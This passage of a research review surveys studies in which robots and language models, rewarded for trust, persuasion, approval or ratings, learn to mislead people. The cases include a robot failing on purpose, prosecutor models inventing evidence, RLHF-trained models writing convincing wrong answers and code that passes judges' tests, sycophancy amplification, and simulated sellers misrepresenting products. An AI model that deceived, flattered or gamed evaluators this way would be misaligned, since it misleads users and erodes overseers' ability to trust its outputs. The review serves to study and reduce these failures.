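The language models in these experiments had no explicit measure of how much anyone trusted them, but some robots have one. In *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), Min Chen and colleagues described a robot that clears a table beside a person, who can either let it move an object or step in. The robot can't observe trust directly, so it keeps an estimate and updates it based on what the person does. It then takes into account how its actions will affect trust when it plans them.

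The robot was rewarded for the team's performance, not for trust. It learned to move cheap, sturdy objects first, so that the person would trust it enough not to interfere when it reached for a glass. The same group later reported that the robot sometimes failed on purpose to lower a person's trust. Too much trust can hurt the team if the person lets the robot attempt something it does badly. The deliberate failures gave people a more suitable level of trust, but by misleading them.

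In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), Yaohui Guo, Cong Shi and Xi Jessie Yang found a different kind of manipulation by a robot that recommends actions to a simulated human partner. When partners who distrusted the robot tended to do the opposite of what it recommended, the robot learned to recommend the wrong action so that they would take the right one. It had no reason to give bad advice if distrustful partners simply ignored it.

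The researchers stopped this by adding a reward for gaining trust, which made the robot more honest and only slightly reduced the team's performance. In their model, people judge the robot by how its recommendations turn out, so it can gain trust only by giving good ones. The shoppers in the hindsight experiment also judged by outcomes, unlike the travellers rating a booking assistant. The robots used fixed models of how trust changes, which may leave out some of the reasons real people trust a robot.

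### Rewarding persuasion

An agent can also earn reward simply for being believed. Wei, Desai and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to act as prosecutors (*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, October 2026). The cases came from trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. In each case, the prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model.

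After every turn, the juror stated a probability that it would convict. The prosecutor's reward was

final probability − starting probability + a small bonus for correct formatting

This rewards the agent for changing someone's mind, which is not quite the same as earning a high trust rating. But as with a trust rating, the agent can raise its score either with good evidence or by misleading the listener. The researchers can check the prosecutor's factual claims against the list of evidence, which serves as the ground truth.

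Some jurors were stubborn and started at a probability of 0.1. Before training, the smaller prosecutor raised this by 0.49 on average and the larger one by 0.37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 0.86. Meanwhile, invented claims grew from about one per case to more than six. The prosecutors also distorted real evidence more often and put more pressure on the juror to change its mind.

After training, the smaller model used false information in nearly 100% of cases with stubborn jurors, compared with 73% with neutral jurors, who started at 0.5, so scepticism did not protect jurors. The trained models also used false information outside the courtroom, in conversations where they had to persuade someone to visit a house or follow advice about nutrition.

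Wei and colleagues examined 8,800 trials for 42 persuasive strategies, 11 of which they considered misconduct, to see which ones the reward had favoured. After allowing for differences between cases, models and instructions, they found that distorting evidence, pressuring the juror and inventing facts were among the strategies most closely associated with conviction, but so were some legitimate ones, such as logical argument. The reward did not distinguish honest from dishonest persuasion, so training could reinforce both.

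The prosecutors may have invented some claims by mistake. When the researchers asked them whether claims they had invented were true, later versions accepted more of the claims than earlier versions did, and all versions answered less accurately when asked mid-trial. Training had apparently made them less able to tell evidence from invention. The shop assistant, by contrast, seemed to keep its knowledge of the products but stop reporting it, though the two studies measured belief in different ways.

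Wei and colleagues compared several remedies:

- Instructions: they gave the models definitions of the acceptable and unacceptable strategies. This reduced misconduct slightly before training, but the models returned to it as training went on. Their written reasoning sometimes showed that they knew a strategy was forbidden just before they used it.
- Clean examples: they first trained the models on trials without misconduct. This worked better at the start but also wore off, though not completely.
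- Detection training: they taught the models to recognise invented claims. The models became almost perfect at this and committed about as much misconduct as before.
- Penalties: they subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misconduct in a trial. This had the largest effect.

The table shows how misconduct and persuasiveness changed over 200 steps of training with penalties and instructions. The clean examples came from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model.

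| Model and remedy | Kinds of misconduct per trial | Change in the juror's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, penalties | −57% | +27% |
| Qwen3-4B, penalties and clean examples | −72% | +31% |
| Qwen3-8B, penalties | −55% | +26% |
| Qwen3-8B, penalties and clean examples | −61% | +49% |

Without penalties, the corresponding gains in persuasiveness were about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one, so much of that improvement seems to have depended on misconduct. The penalties reduced pressure on the juror more than they reduced false or distorted evidence.

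The same model judged misconduct for the penalties and counted it afterwards, so its count was not an independent measure of how much misconduct occurred. The prosecutors may partly have learned to commit misconduct that the model did not detect, much as the filtered booking assistant had replaced lies with discouragement.

Another approach is to reward the agent for leaving the listener with accurate beliefs. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures deception by how far a listener's beliefs end up from the truth. Suppose a house has no garage, and a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that it has one. The seller truthfully says that parking is never a problem. If this raises the buyer's estimate to 80%, the estimate is 30 points further from the truth. The measure therefore covers true but misleading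 statements as well as lies, and it agreed with people's judgements of deception better than the existing measures tested.

Abdulhai and colleagues used this measure as a reward and reported 77.6% less deception than in other models trained to follow instructions. The method does not reward the agent for being liked or believed. But developers can use it only where the truth is already on record, as with the features of an invented house. It also relies on a language model to estimate what the listener believes, and an agent could learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

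## Language models trained on human judgement: a disputed finding

Simulated raters may have weaknesses that real people lack. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models with rewards that were based on people's judgements or designed to resemble those judgements, then paid other people to judge the models' answers. They reported that training made wrong answers more convincing without making right answers more common. Three other researchers later found faults in the training setup. When they corrected one of the experiments, the model learned to give more right answers.

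### More approval, no more right answers

One task was reading comprehension. The model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit had decided which answer was correct. The other task was to write a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test for that problem. Each problem had an average of 34 tests.

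The researchers ran three training experiments, each with a different reward:

- Reading, task-specific reward: a reward model that predicted people's verdicts on answers and arguments. The verdicts came from an earlier study without time limits.
- Reading, general reward: a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models.
- Programming: one point if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, and nothing otherwise. The researchers lacked enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so they imitated their judges, who typically wrote two or three simple tests. The correlation between this reward and a person's verdict was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two people.

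For each task, people judged answers that the model gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which version had written them. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Measure | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
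|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. After training with the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than if they had tossed a coin.

The abstract gives the rise in the false positive rate as "24.1%" for questions and "18.3%" for programs, but these are percentage points. In both cases, people became about 60% more likely, in relative terms, to accept a wrong answer.

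Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 per comparison. With one verdict on each answer, chance would typically shift the difference by about seven percentage points. A few gullible judges can't explain the difference, because error rates rose for more than 70% of the readers and for nine of the ten programmers. The programmers even spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

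The researchers also trained models directly on correctness. These models gave more right answers, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the other models became misleading because of what the reward favoured, rather than because of training itself.

### How the wrong answers persuaded people

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. In a question about funding open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with invented, official-sounding quotations about economic benefits, and a judge accepted the answer, citing the statistics in them. The trained model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support its answer. The original model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which showed that its argument was unreliable. The trained model argued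 consistently, and its reasoning errors were harder to spot.

Incorrect programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests that a judge wrote, while those from the original model typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. But judges could easily find the mistake in the original model's program because it was neatly divided into parts. The trained model's program used hard-to-follow nested loops, so the judges relied on their own tests, and the program passed them all.

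The trained model also made fewer of the errors that judges look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. It had learned to avoid the mistakes people catch. A booking assistant might similarly admit only the failures that travellers are likely to discover.

### Faults in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-examined the study. They had planned to build on it, but when they ran its code, the reading models they trained gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen's team had released already chose B for 88.5% of the questions.

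Chandna and colleagues traced this to two faults in the reading experiments:

- The reward models did not see the passage. They scored an argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, so they could not tell a real quotation from an invented one.
- The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage, because the code cut it off after a few hundred tokens. When the researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare the full and shortened passages, it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to answer the question.

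The original reading model answered correctly about 52% of the time before training and 50% afterwards, which is what guessing would achieve. It had little chance of earning more reward by finding the right answer, but it could still learn to argue better. The booking assistant trained on simulated users faced a similar limit because its booking tool always failed. Such experiments can show that an agent learns to manipulate when honest improvement is nearly impossible, but not whether it would still manipulate if it could improve honestly.

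Chandna and colleagues say that the paper mentions neither fault. But a table in its appendix lists the reward models' inputs, and the passage isn't among them. The table doesn't explain the omission or mention that the code shortened the passages.

The programming experiment had milder faults. It cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that confused the judges. But the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the result.

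### What the corrected run showed

Chandna and colleagues corrected only the reading experiment with the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can process longer texts. They also rewrote the instructions so that the model in training reasoned before answering and the reward model accounted for whether quotations were genuine.

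The original code reproduced the pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. In the corrected run, both rose, and accuracy went from 49% to 72%.

To separate the effects of these changes, the critics ran the new model with the new instructions but restored the faults. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so the missing text clearly prevented the model from learning to answer correctly. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The new model or the new instructions must therefore have removed the decline, and they did not test which. This undercuts the claim in their summary that the faults were entirely responsible for the decline. They see the result as a sign that the original finding is fragile, since a modest change of model or wording was enough to remove it.

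The critics did not repeat the human part of the study, so we don't know how convincing the corrected model's remaining errors were. The model could be right more often and still be more persuasive when wrong. Even then, people might accept fewer wrong answers overall. If their false positive rate stayed at 70.2%, the highest in the original study, they would accept about 20 wrong answers in every 100 answers from the corrected model, compared with 35 from the original trained model and 22 from the model before training.

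### The original team's reply

Wen's team replied that they had made the reward models flawed on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. The first author pointed out that judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. The team had never told the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception, so they still regard its deception of the judges as unintended. They described the work as a "model organism", a simplified system built to study a problem. They also said that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

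The critics answered that the judges in the earlier research had other help, such as a tool that checked quotations. A rushed reader can also look up a suspicious quotation, as the judges in Wen's own study could, but a reward model without the passage cannot. The reply about shortened inputs is even weaker, because although some companies may well train models this way by accident, the paper presented its setup as standard practice and contrasted it with experiments that use artificial rewards.

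### How much of the finding survives

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in real products trained on user feedback, and Carroll himself co-wrote the study of simulated users that demonstrated the danger. They question how often it happens in ordinary RLHF, where paid annotators give the ratings.

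The measurement method also holds up. Wen and colleagues used new judges and a ground-truth measure that was not part of the reward, and they compared the same questions before and after training. Approval alone would have suggested that the models had improved.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The 24-point rise comes from a model that rarely had the information to answer correctly and was trained with a reward model that couldn't check its claims, so we can't treat it as an estimate for RLHF in general. The 18-point rise for programs is more credible, because that experiment had smaller faults and nobody has shown that correcting them removes the rise. But its reward came from two simple tests, not from anyone's ratings. It shows that training against a weak check can produce work that passes people's equally weak checks.

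### Do real preferences favour agreement?

One way to estimate the danger is to look for the incentive in the preference data that companies use for training. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this with 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset published by Anthropic, each with a person's choice of the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. The researchers then fitted the earlier formula for such choices, but put this sum in place of β(G(A) − G(B)):

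α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

where φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and α is the weight that people seem to give that feature.

Any single feature changed the chance that a response was preferred by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. People also favoured truthful answers. Training on these preferences would therefore reward both honesty and sycophancy, and the result would depend on which was easier for the model to increase.

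When the researchers optimised answers against the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also used this reward model to choose the best of several answers. The chosen answers were more truthful when the researchers first prompted the reward model with a conversation in which the user asked for the truth.

Agreement isn't always a fault, however, since users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, re-analysed that Anthropic dataset and two others, using a language model to judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one:

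| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Crowdworkers imagining they were the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. The preference for agreeable answers was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, which makes it unlikely that annotators simply like flattery. But Chatbot Arena users strongly favoured agreement with mistaken claims about morality and relationships, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured disagreement. The preference may therefore depend heavily on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge. Unlike the 2023 analysis, these comparisons don't control for other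 qualities of the answers, so part of the preference for agreeable answers could be a preference for better writing.

### How training amplifies a small preference

Even a modest preference can have large effects after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Suppose the starting model agrees with the belief in a share p of its answers and corrects the user in the rest. If RLHF finds the best policy under the usual KL penalty, the new share of agreeing answers is

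p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of e^(k·reward) among the agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average among the correcting answers, and k measures how strongly training optimizes for reward. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose a travel assistant agrees with a false belief about visa rules 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer earns 0.5 points more than every correcting one. At k = 1 the share of agreeing answers rises to 29%, and at k = 4 to 65%. If correcting answers earned 0.5 points more instead, training at k = 4 would cut the share of agreeing answers to about 3%.

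The result also depends on how often the starting model agrees with the false belief. If it agreed 1% of the time, agreement would reach only 7% at k = 4, even though the reward favours agreement. If it never agreed, this kind of training could not make it start. Biased raters therefore have less effect on a model that is already confident of the facts.

When training pressure is weak, agreeing answers become more common if their average reward is higher than that of correcting answers, and less common if it is lower. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can make agreement more common even when correcting answers have the higher average reward, as in the earlier examples of heavy-tailed errors.

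Shapira and colleagues also find that, under the standard model of preferences, agreement gets the higher average reward when the average log-odds that people prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one are positive. This average can be negative even if people usually prefer agreement. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer agreement in nine out of ten comparisons, but only 1% do in the tenth, where the correction is exceptionally good. The log-odds are 0.41 in each of the nine and −4.60 in the tenth, so the average is about −0.1 and correction gets a slightly higher average reward.

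To measure how often the reward favours agreement, the researchers added a user's mistaken opinion to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The corrections earned the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers did so on roughly 30% to 40%.

They then had another model produce several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward had favoured it and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the corresponding model without it. These tests support the account of amplification but involved no new human ratings, so they can't show how much of the reward models' preference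 for agreement came from people and how much from errors in learning what people prefer. The theory also assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation.

The remedy that follows from the analysis is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the visa example, a penalty of 0.5 points would keep agreement at its original 20%. This would stop training from making the assistant more sycophantic but would not remove its existing sycophancy. The developer would also need to know which beliefs are false and reliably detect agreement with them. A model could learn to agree in ways the detector misses, for example by framing the facts selectively. Shapira and colleagues did not test their version of the penalty in training.

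They also conjecture, but do not test, that sycophancy will be worse when the person asking the question also rates the answer, because a user with a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that shares it. An independent annotator is less likely to have the same misconception. If they are right, training on users' thumbs-ups is riskier than training on paid annotators' choices, the distinction Chandna and colleagues drew.

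## Reputation in simulated markets and groups of agents

In the experiments described so far, ratings changed agents through training. A language model can also respond to a rating without training, if its instructions include the score and a reason to improve it. Some researchers study this by having language models run simulated shops. Others train simpler agents in groups whose members judge one another. In both kinds of simulation, researchers can see everything an agent does, so they always have a ground-truth measure.

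### Sellers that can see their ratings

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, describe TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market where ten sellers and ten buyers trade for ten rounds. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, plays all of them. In each round, sellers choose the real quality of their products and the quality they advertise. Buyers see the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings, learn the real quality only after paying, and then press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The platform sets the prices, which lead to these results per product:

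| Real quality | Advertised quality | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | $4 | $4 |
| Low | Low | $1 | $1 |
| Low | High | $6 | −$4 |

A seller's budget covers four high-quality products or nine low-quality ones per round. Selling high quality honestly therefore earns at most $16, while passing off low quality as high earns up to $54.

The researchers told sellers to maximise profit and left them free to advertise any quality, but didn't tell them to cheat. In every round they also interviewed each seller about five weaknesses of reputation systems. The sellers kept no memory of the interviews, so the questions couldn't affect later trading. Each question offered one exploitative answer and one well-behaved answer:

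| Situation and exploitative answer | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| The market is about to close for good: switch to low quality | 100% |
| Past fraud has brought many bad reviews: start again under a new identity | 63% |
| The market has just opened and buyers know nothing: sell low quality | 43% |
| A good reputation brings long-term success: cut prices to gain one quickly | 23% |
| Ratings appear with a delay: act dishonestly until they do | 16% |

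The unanimous first answer fits the theory of repeated dealing, in which honesty loses its value once there is no future business. But the questions were hypothetical, and their wording seems to matter. The least popular exploitative answer is the only one that contains the word "dishonestly". In the question about the last round, sellers agreed to sell low quality, which is dishonest only if they advertise it as high. In the question about a new identity, every seller had to imagine a history of fraud, whether or not it had one. The percentages therefore measure what sellers choose when an interviewer points out a loophole, and some sellers might never have found the loophole on their own.

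The sellers' behaviour is better evidence. They took a new identity in about 11 of the 100 decisions in each run. With only ratings to restrain them, they sold an average of 45.8 misrepresented products per run, or 17% of everything they sold as high quality. This number varied a lot, and in the runs that Lei and colleagues report alongside the interviews, sellers listed an average of 131.6 misrepresented products.

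Even so, the sellers cheated far less than a profit-maximiser would have. Buyers had so much money that they bought every product on offer, and a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. The most profitable plan was therefore to misrepresent every product in every round. But the sellers had been told that a higher rating might attract more buyers, so their honesty may have been a strategy based on a false belief. It may also have been a habit from GPT-4o's earlier training. Some of it was probably strategic, because in the last three rounds the sellers wrote more openly about deception when reasoning about products they misrepresented.

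### Staking money on a claim

In a second version of the market, sellers could stake $8 on a claim of high quality. A buyer who received low quality could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake, leaving the seller with a $2 loss instead of a $6 profit. If buyers challenge false claims with probability p, a seller who stakes a false claim earns $(6 − 8p) on average, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale when p exceeds 1/4. Staking a true claim costs nothing, because the seller gets the money back.

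With stakes available, misrepresented sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, or from 17% to 4% of products sold as high quality. Sellers' total profit rose by about a third and buyers' total gain nearly doubled, because sellers made more high-quality products.

Lei and colleagues conclude that the threat of losing the stake discouraged deception. But it seems that no seller ever lost a stake, because the reported profits are exactly what sellers would earn if every misrepresented product brought in the full $6. Either sellers staked money only on true claims, or buyers didn't challenge the false ones.

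Stakes were also voluntary, and buyers still bought everything, so sellers who stopped cheating gave up money they could have kept earning by cheating without a stake. Perhaps they expected buyers to avoid products without a stake, since their instructions described a stake as a signal of confidence to buyers. The instructions also stated the penalty for a false claim, which may have made honesty seem safer. The experiment therefore shows that sellers cheat less under rules that describe such a penalty, but not that the penalty itself ever affected them.

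Next, the researchers let sellers send one another messages and opened the channel with bad news about the economy. The table gives the average number of misrepresented sales per run:

| Communication and news | Ratings only | Ratings and stakes |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Communication, higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Communication, price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Communication, urgent debt | 9.6 | 1.0 |

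Under ratings alone, sellers cheated about 80% less than before, even though the bad news was supposed to tempt them to cheat. They even cheated less than sellers with stakes had without communication. No runs had communication without bad news, so we can't tell which of the two caused the drop.

Stakes reduced cheating further when the news was about fees or debt, but made almost no difference when it was about a price war. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the price-war results varied by seven or eight sales from run to run. Lei and colleagues suggest that stakes work less well when competition reduces profit margins. But the price war was only described in the message. The platform's prices stayed fixed, so honest sellers' margins did not change.

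Lei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that gives the main result some support. In it, language models selling to human buyers also misrepresented products when ratings were the only restraint, and did so less when their claims carried a stake.

### A penalty based on complaints

Stakes work only if someone can find out whether a claim was true. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for platforms that can't find out and see only customers' complaints. They tested it on language models that write listings for products from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Each model is given some of the product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, and can add claims such as "organic". They measured fabrication as the share of added claims that the product's full record doesn't support.

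Asking sellers to be honest didn't work. When the researchers told them to list only genuine attributes but also pressed them to beat their rivals, the sellers fabricated 63% to 80% of the added claims. But the instructions conflicted. One told sellers to "Ignore generic disclaimers".

The platform in the study observes a complaint rate D, which depends on how many buyers the seller misleads:

D = p_det(r) × H + p_false × (1 − H) + noise

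Here r is the seller's reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, and H is the harm, roughly the share of buyers who receive a false claim. A misled buyer complains with probability p_det, and a satisfied buyer complains by mistake with probability p_false. H rises with fabrication, and it rises with reputation because a trusted seller reaches more buyers.

Reputation recovers a little in every round and falls by a penalty:

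penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where c sets the overall strength. The researchers call this rule CARP. The threshold τ is the complaint rate that the platform forgives. With mistaken complaints at about 5%, they set it at 7.5%, so that an honest seller normally loses nothing. A real platform would have to estimate the rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers with the fewest complaints, which works only while nearly honest sellers are the largest group.

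The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty harsher for sellers with better reputations. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. Their value of λ, about 3.6, corresponds to a market in which misled buyers are about 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with no reputation as about one with a perfect reputation. The platform can't measure this ratio because it has no data on which buyers were misled.

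An example with invented complaint rates in that ratio shows what the two adjustments do:

| | No reputation | Perfect reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Misled buyers who complain | 92% | 20% |
| Complaint rate if the seller misleads 60% of buyers | 57% | 14% |
| Excess over the 7.5% threshold | 49.7 points | 6.5 points |
| Excess after multiplying by 1 + 3.6r | 49.7 points | 29.9 points |
| Buyers the seller can mislead without any penalty | 3% | 17% |

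Under a flat penalty, the trusted seller would lose only 13% as much as the unknown one for the same lies. The multiplier raises this to 60%. But it doesn't apply to complaints below the threshold, so the most trusted sellers can still mislead more buyers than other sellers can without being penalized.

Of the penalty rules tested in the simulations, CARP gave the best overall result for buyers and honest sellers. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty and 89% under a version of CARP without the threshold. Some of the protection for buyers doesn't require sellers to change, because a seller with a poor reputation sells less and its false claims reach fewer people.

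### Why the sellers stopped fabricating

To find out whether the penalty also made sellers more honest, Yang and colleagues compared four groups, or arms, over six rounds:

| Arm | Penalty for complaints | Note to the seller |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | No | General advice to review its work |
| C | Yes | General advice to review its work |
| D | Yes | SPARC note about its losses |

In arms A and B, lying carries no penalty because the seller's reputation stays high whatever the seller claims. In arm D, sellers receive the SPARC note after a round in which their reputation has fallen. The note says that their reputation and sales fell because of whatever they changed in their last listing, and instructs them to reverse that change. It doesn't mention honesty. The general advice in arms B and C is a placebo, about as long as the SPARC note and given in the same rounds.

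The placebo and the penalty alone each had almost no effect on fabrication. Sellers in arm C could see their star rating fall, but they fabricated about as much as sellers who faced no penalty for lying. In arm D, which used a version of the note that stayed in place after the first loss, the fabricated share of added claims was 0.17 to 0.62 lower than in arm B, depending on the model. The largest reductions were in Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, the open models that had fabricated most.

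Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers acted out of self-interest, since they fabricated when it didn't reduce their sales and held back when it did. But sellers in arm C also lost sales and didn't hold back. Only sellers in arm D received a note explaining what had gone wrong and what to do about it. No arm combined this note with the ability to lie without losing sales, so the experiment can't show whether sellers were protecting their sales or following the note's instructions. A seller that obeyed the note without understanding it would also fabricate less whenever its last change had been a false claim.

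The sellers' written explanations don't settle the matter either. In 62% to 80% of rounds in arm D, sellers wrote that they would remove a claim they had added because it had hurt their reputation. Such explanations were almost absent when lying carried no penalty. Yang and colleagues treat them as evidence of self-correction rather than compliance with a rule. But the SPARC note had given the sellers most of this explanation. The classifier also counted an explanation as compliance only if it cited a rule about honesty, and the note contained no such rule.

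The researchers also stated the incentive openly, telling sellers in every round that unsupported claims would lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer buyers. Under the penalty, sellers often wrote that they would correct themselves, but about half of their added claims were still fabricated, compared with between 6% and 31% with the SPARC note. A direct order after a loss evidently changed behaviour more than an explanation did, though the order and its timing varied together, so their effects can't be separated.

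### Honest until the score recovers

The first version of the SPARC note appeared only in the round after a loss. Sellers then removed false claims and their reputation recovered, so the notes stopped and the false claims came back.

In the later version, the note stayed in the seller's instructions after the first loss, with a warning that the old change would lose sales again even though the score had recovered. Fabrication stayed low, at about 0.20 for Llama and 0.16 for Gemma. Yang and colleagues describe this as stable honesty, but it lasted only as long as the reminder did, over a handful of rounds. The models themselves had not changed, and they fabricated freely when given the same task with no reminder and no penalty for lying.

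A marketplace may need only conditional honesty, provided that lies keep producing complaints. The complaint equation makes that condition easier to meet than it would be in reality, because it gives every false claim from a seller the same chance of drawing a complaint. A real buyer will notice when a "waterproof" jacket leaks but may never discover that a shirt isn't organic. A seller that learned the difference could stop making false claims that buyers will notice and keep making the ones they won't, just as the earlier booking assistant admitted failures with hotels and lied about refunds.

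To test one way of gaming the penalty, the researchers told sellers that the platform forgives a low rate of complaints and instructed them to fabricate as much as they could without exceeding it. The sellers misjudged the limit. They fabricated between 47% and 77% of their added claims, misled 24% to 35% of buyers, and lost their reputation. A seller that calculated the limit perfectly would mislead only about 2% of buyers and never be penalized. That figure assumes that misled buyers usually complain. If only 30% of them did, it would rise to about 9%. A more capable seller could therefore mislead fewer buyers than these sellers did while keeping its excellent rating.

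### When nobody acts on reputations

The sellers in these markets ran on GPT-4o, Llama and other models that had already learned about honesty and business. Agents that learn from scratch lack this background, so their behavior shows more directly what a reputation system rewards. Most experiments with such agents use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

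Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, had ten agents play this game in random pairs. Cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 5. Each agent had a public label, good or bad, and could base its choice on its partner's label. A central judge updated the labels by a rule called stern judging. An agent earned a good label by cooperating with a good partner or refusing to cooperate with a bad one, and a bad label otherwise.

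Evolutionary models, in which agents copy others who do well, predict 70% to 75% cooperation under this rule. But the learning agents mostly defected, and cooperated hardly more than they did under a useless rule that labelled everyone bad. Even when cooperation gave the partner 10 instead of 5, their cooperation rate reached only about 40%.

The labels were accurate, but they mattered only if other agents acted on them. If everyone helps only partners with good labels, refusing to help saves 1 now but may lose 5 in the next encounter. But a good label brings no benefit if everyone ignores the labels, so helping is a loss. Either pattern sustains itself once established. Agents behave erratically while they are still learning, so their labels predict little at first, and the group tends to settle into defection before a good label is worth having.

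The researchers found two remedies. The first replaced some of the learners with fixed agents that always helped partners labelled good and refused those labelled bad. When fixed agents made up 20% of the group, agents reliably benefited from having a good label, and the learners came to follow the same rule. The second changed the reward so that each agent cared partly about how well its strategy would do against a copy of itself. This raised cooperation to at most 75%, because some groups split over what the labels meant, with some agents helping only partners labelled bad. With both remedies, 5% fixed agents were enough for at least 90% cooperation.

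By design, the learners helped partners because a good label would bring help in return, and they defected when too few agents responded to labels.

### Paying agents for their reputation

Another way to give a good reputation value is to make it part of the reward. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, trained groups of agents with

reward = payoff from the game + β × reputation

where reputation is the average of other agents' recent opinions, on a scale from −1 to 1, and β was 1 in every experiment. Agents form opinions from what they see and may then share them with others. The experiments varied how far these opinions travel, from not at all to the whole group.

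In the first game, 15 agents played a prisoner's dilemma for 1,000 rounds in randomly drawn groups of five. Everyone in a group rated its cooperators positively. Cooperators rated defectors negatively, and defectors did not rate each other. The agents learned to defect when there was no reputation system, but with one they cooperated in about 95% of rounds, no matter how far opinions spread.

The size of the reward explains much of this. Once reputations have settled, an agent that always makes the same choice earns the following per round:

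| The agent's choice | Others cooperate | Others defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Defect | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

The first number in each sum is the payoff from the game and the second is the reputation. Counting only the payoff, defecting always earns one more point than cooperating. Adding reputation makes cooperating better among cooperators and no worse among defectors, which removes the dilemma. Among cooperators, cooperating is better for any β above 0.5.

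The agents therefore had a reason to cooperate even if nobody treated them differently because of their reputation. Wu and Silva compared them with agents that had no reputations. To separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the information, the experiment would also need agents that could see reputations but got no reward for having a good one. The results of Anastassacos and colleagues suggest that such agents might well have kept defecting.

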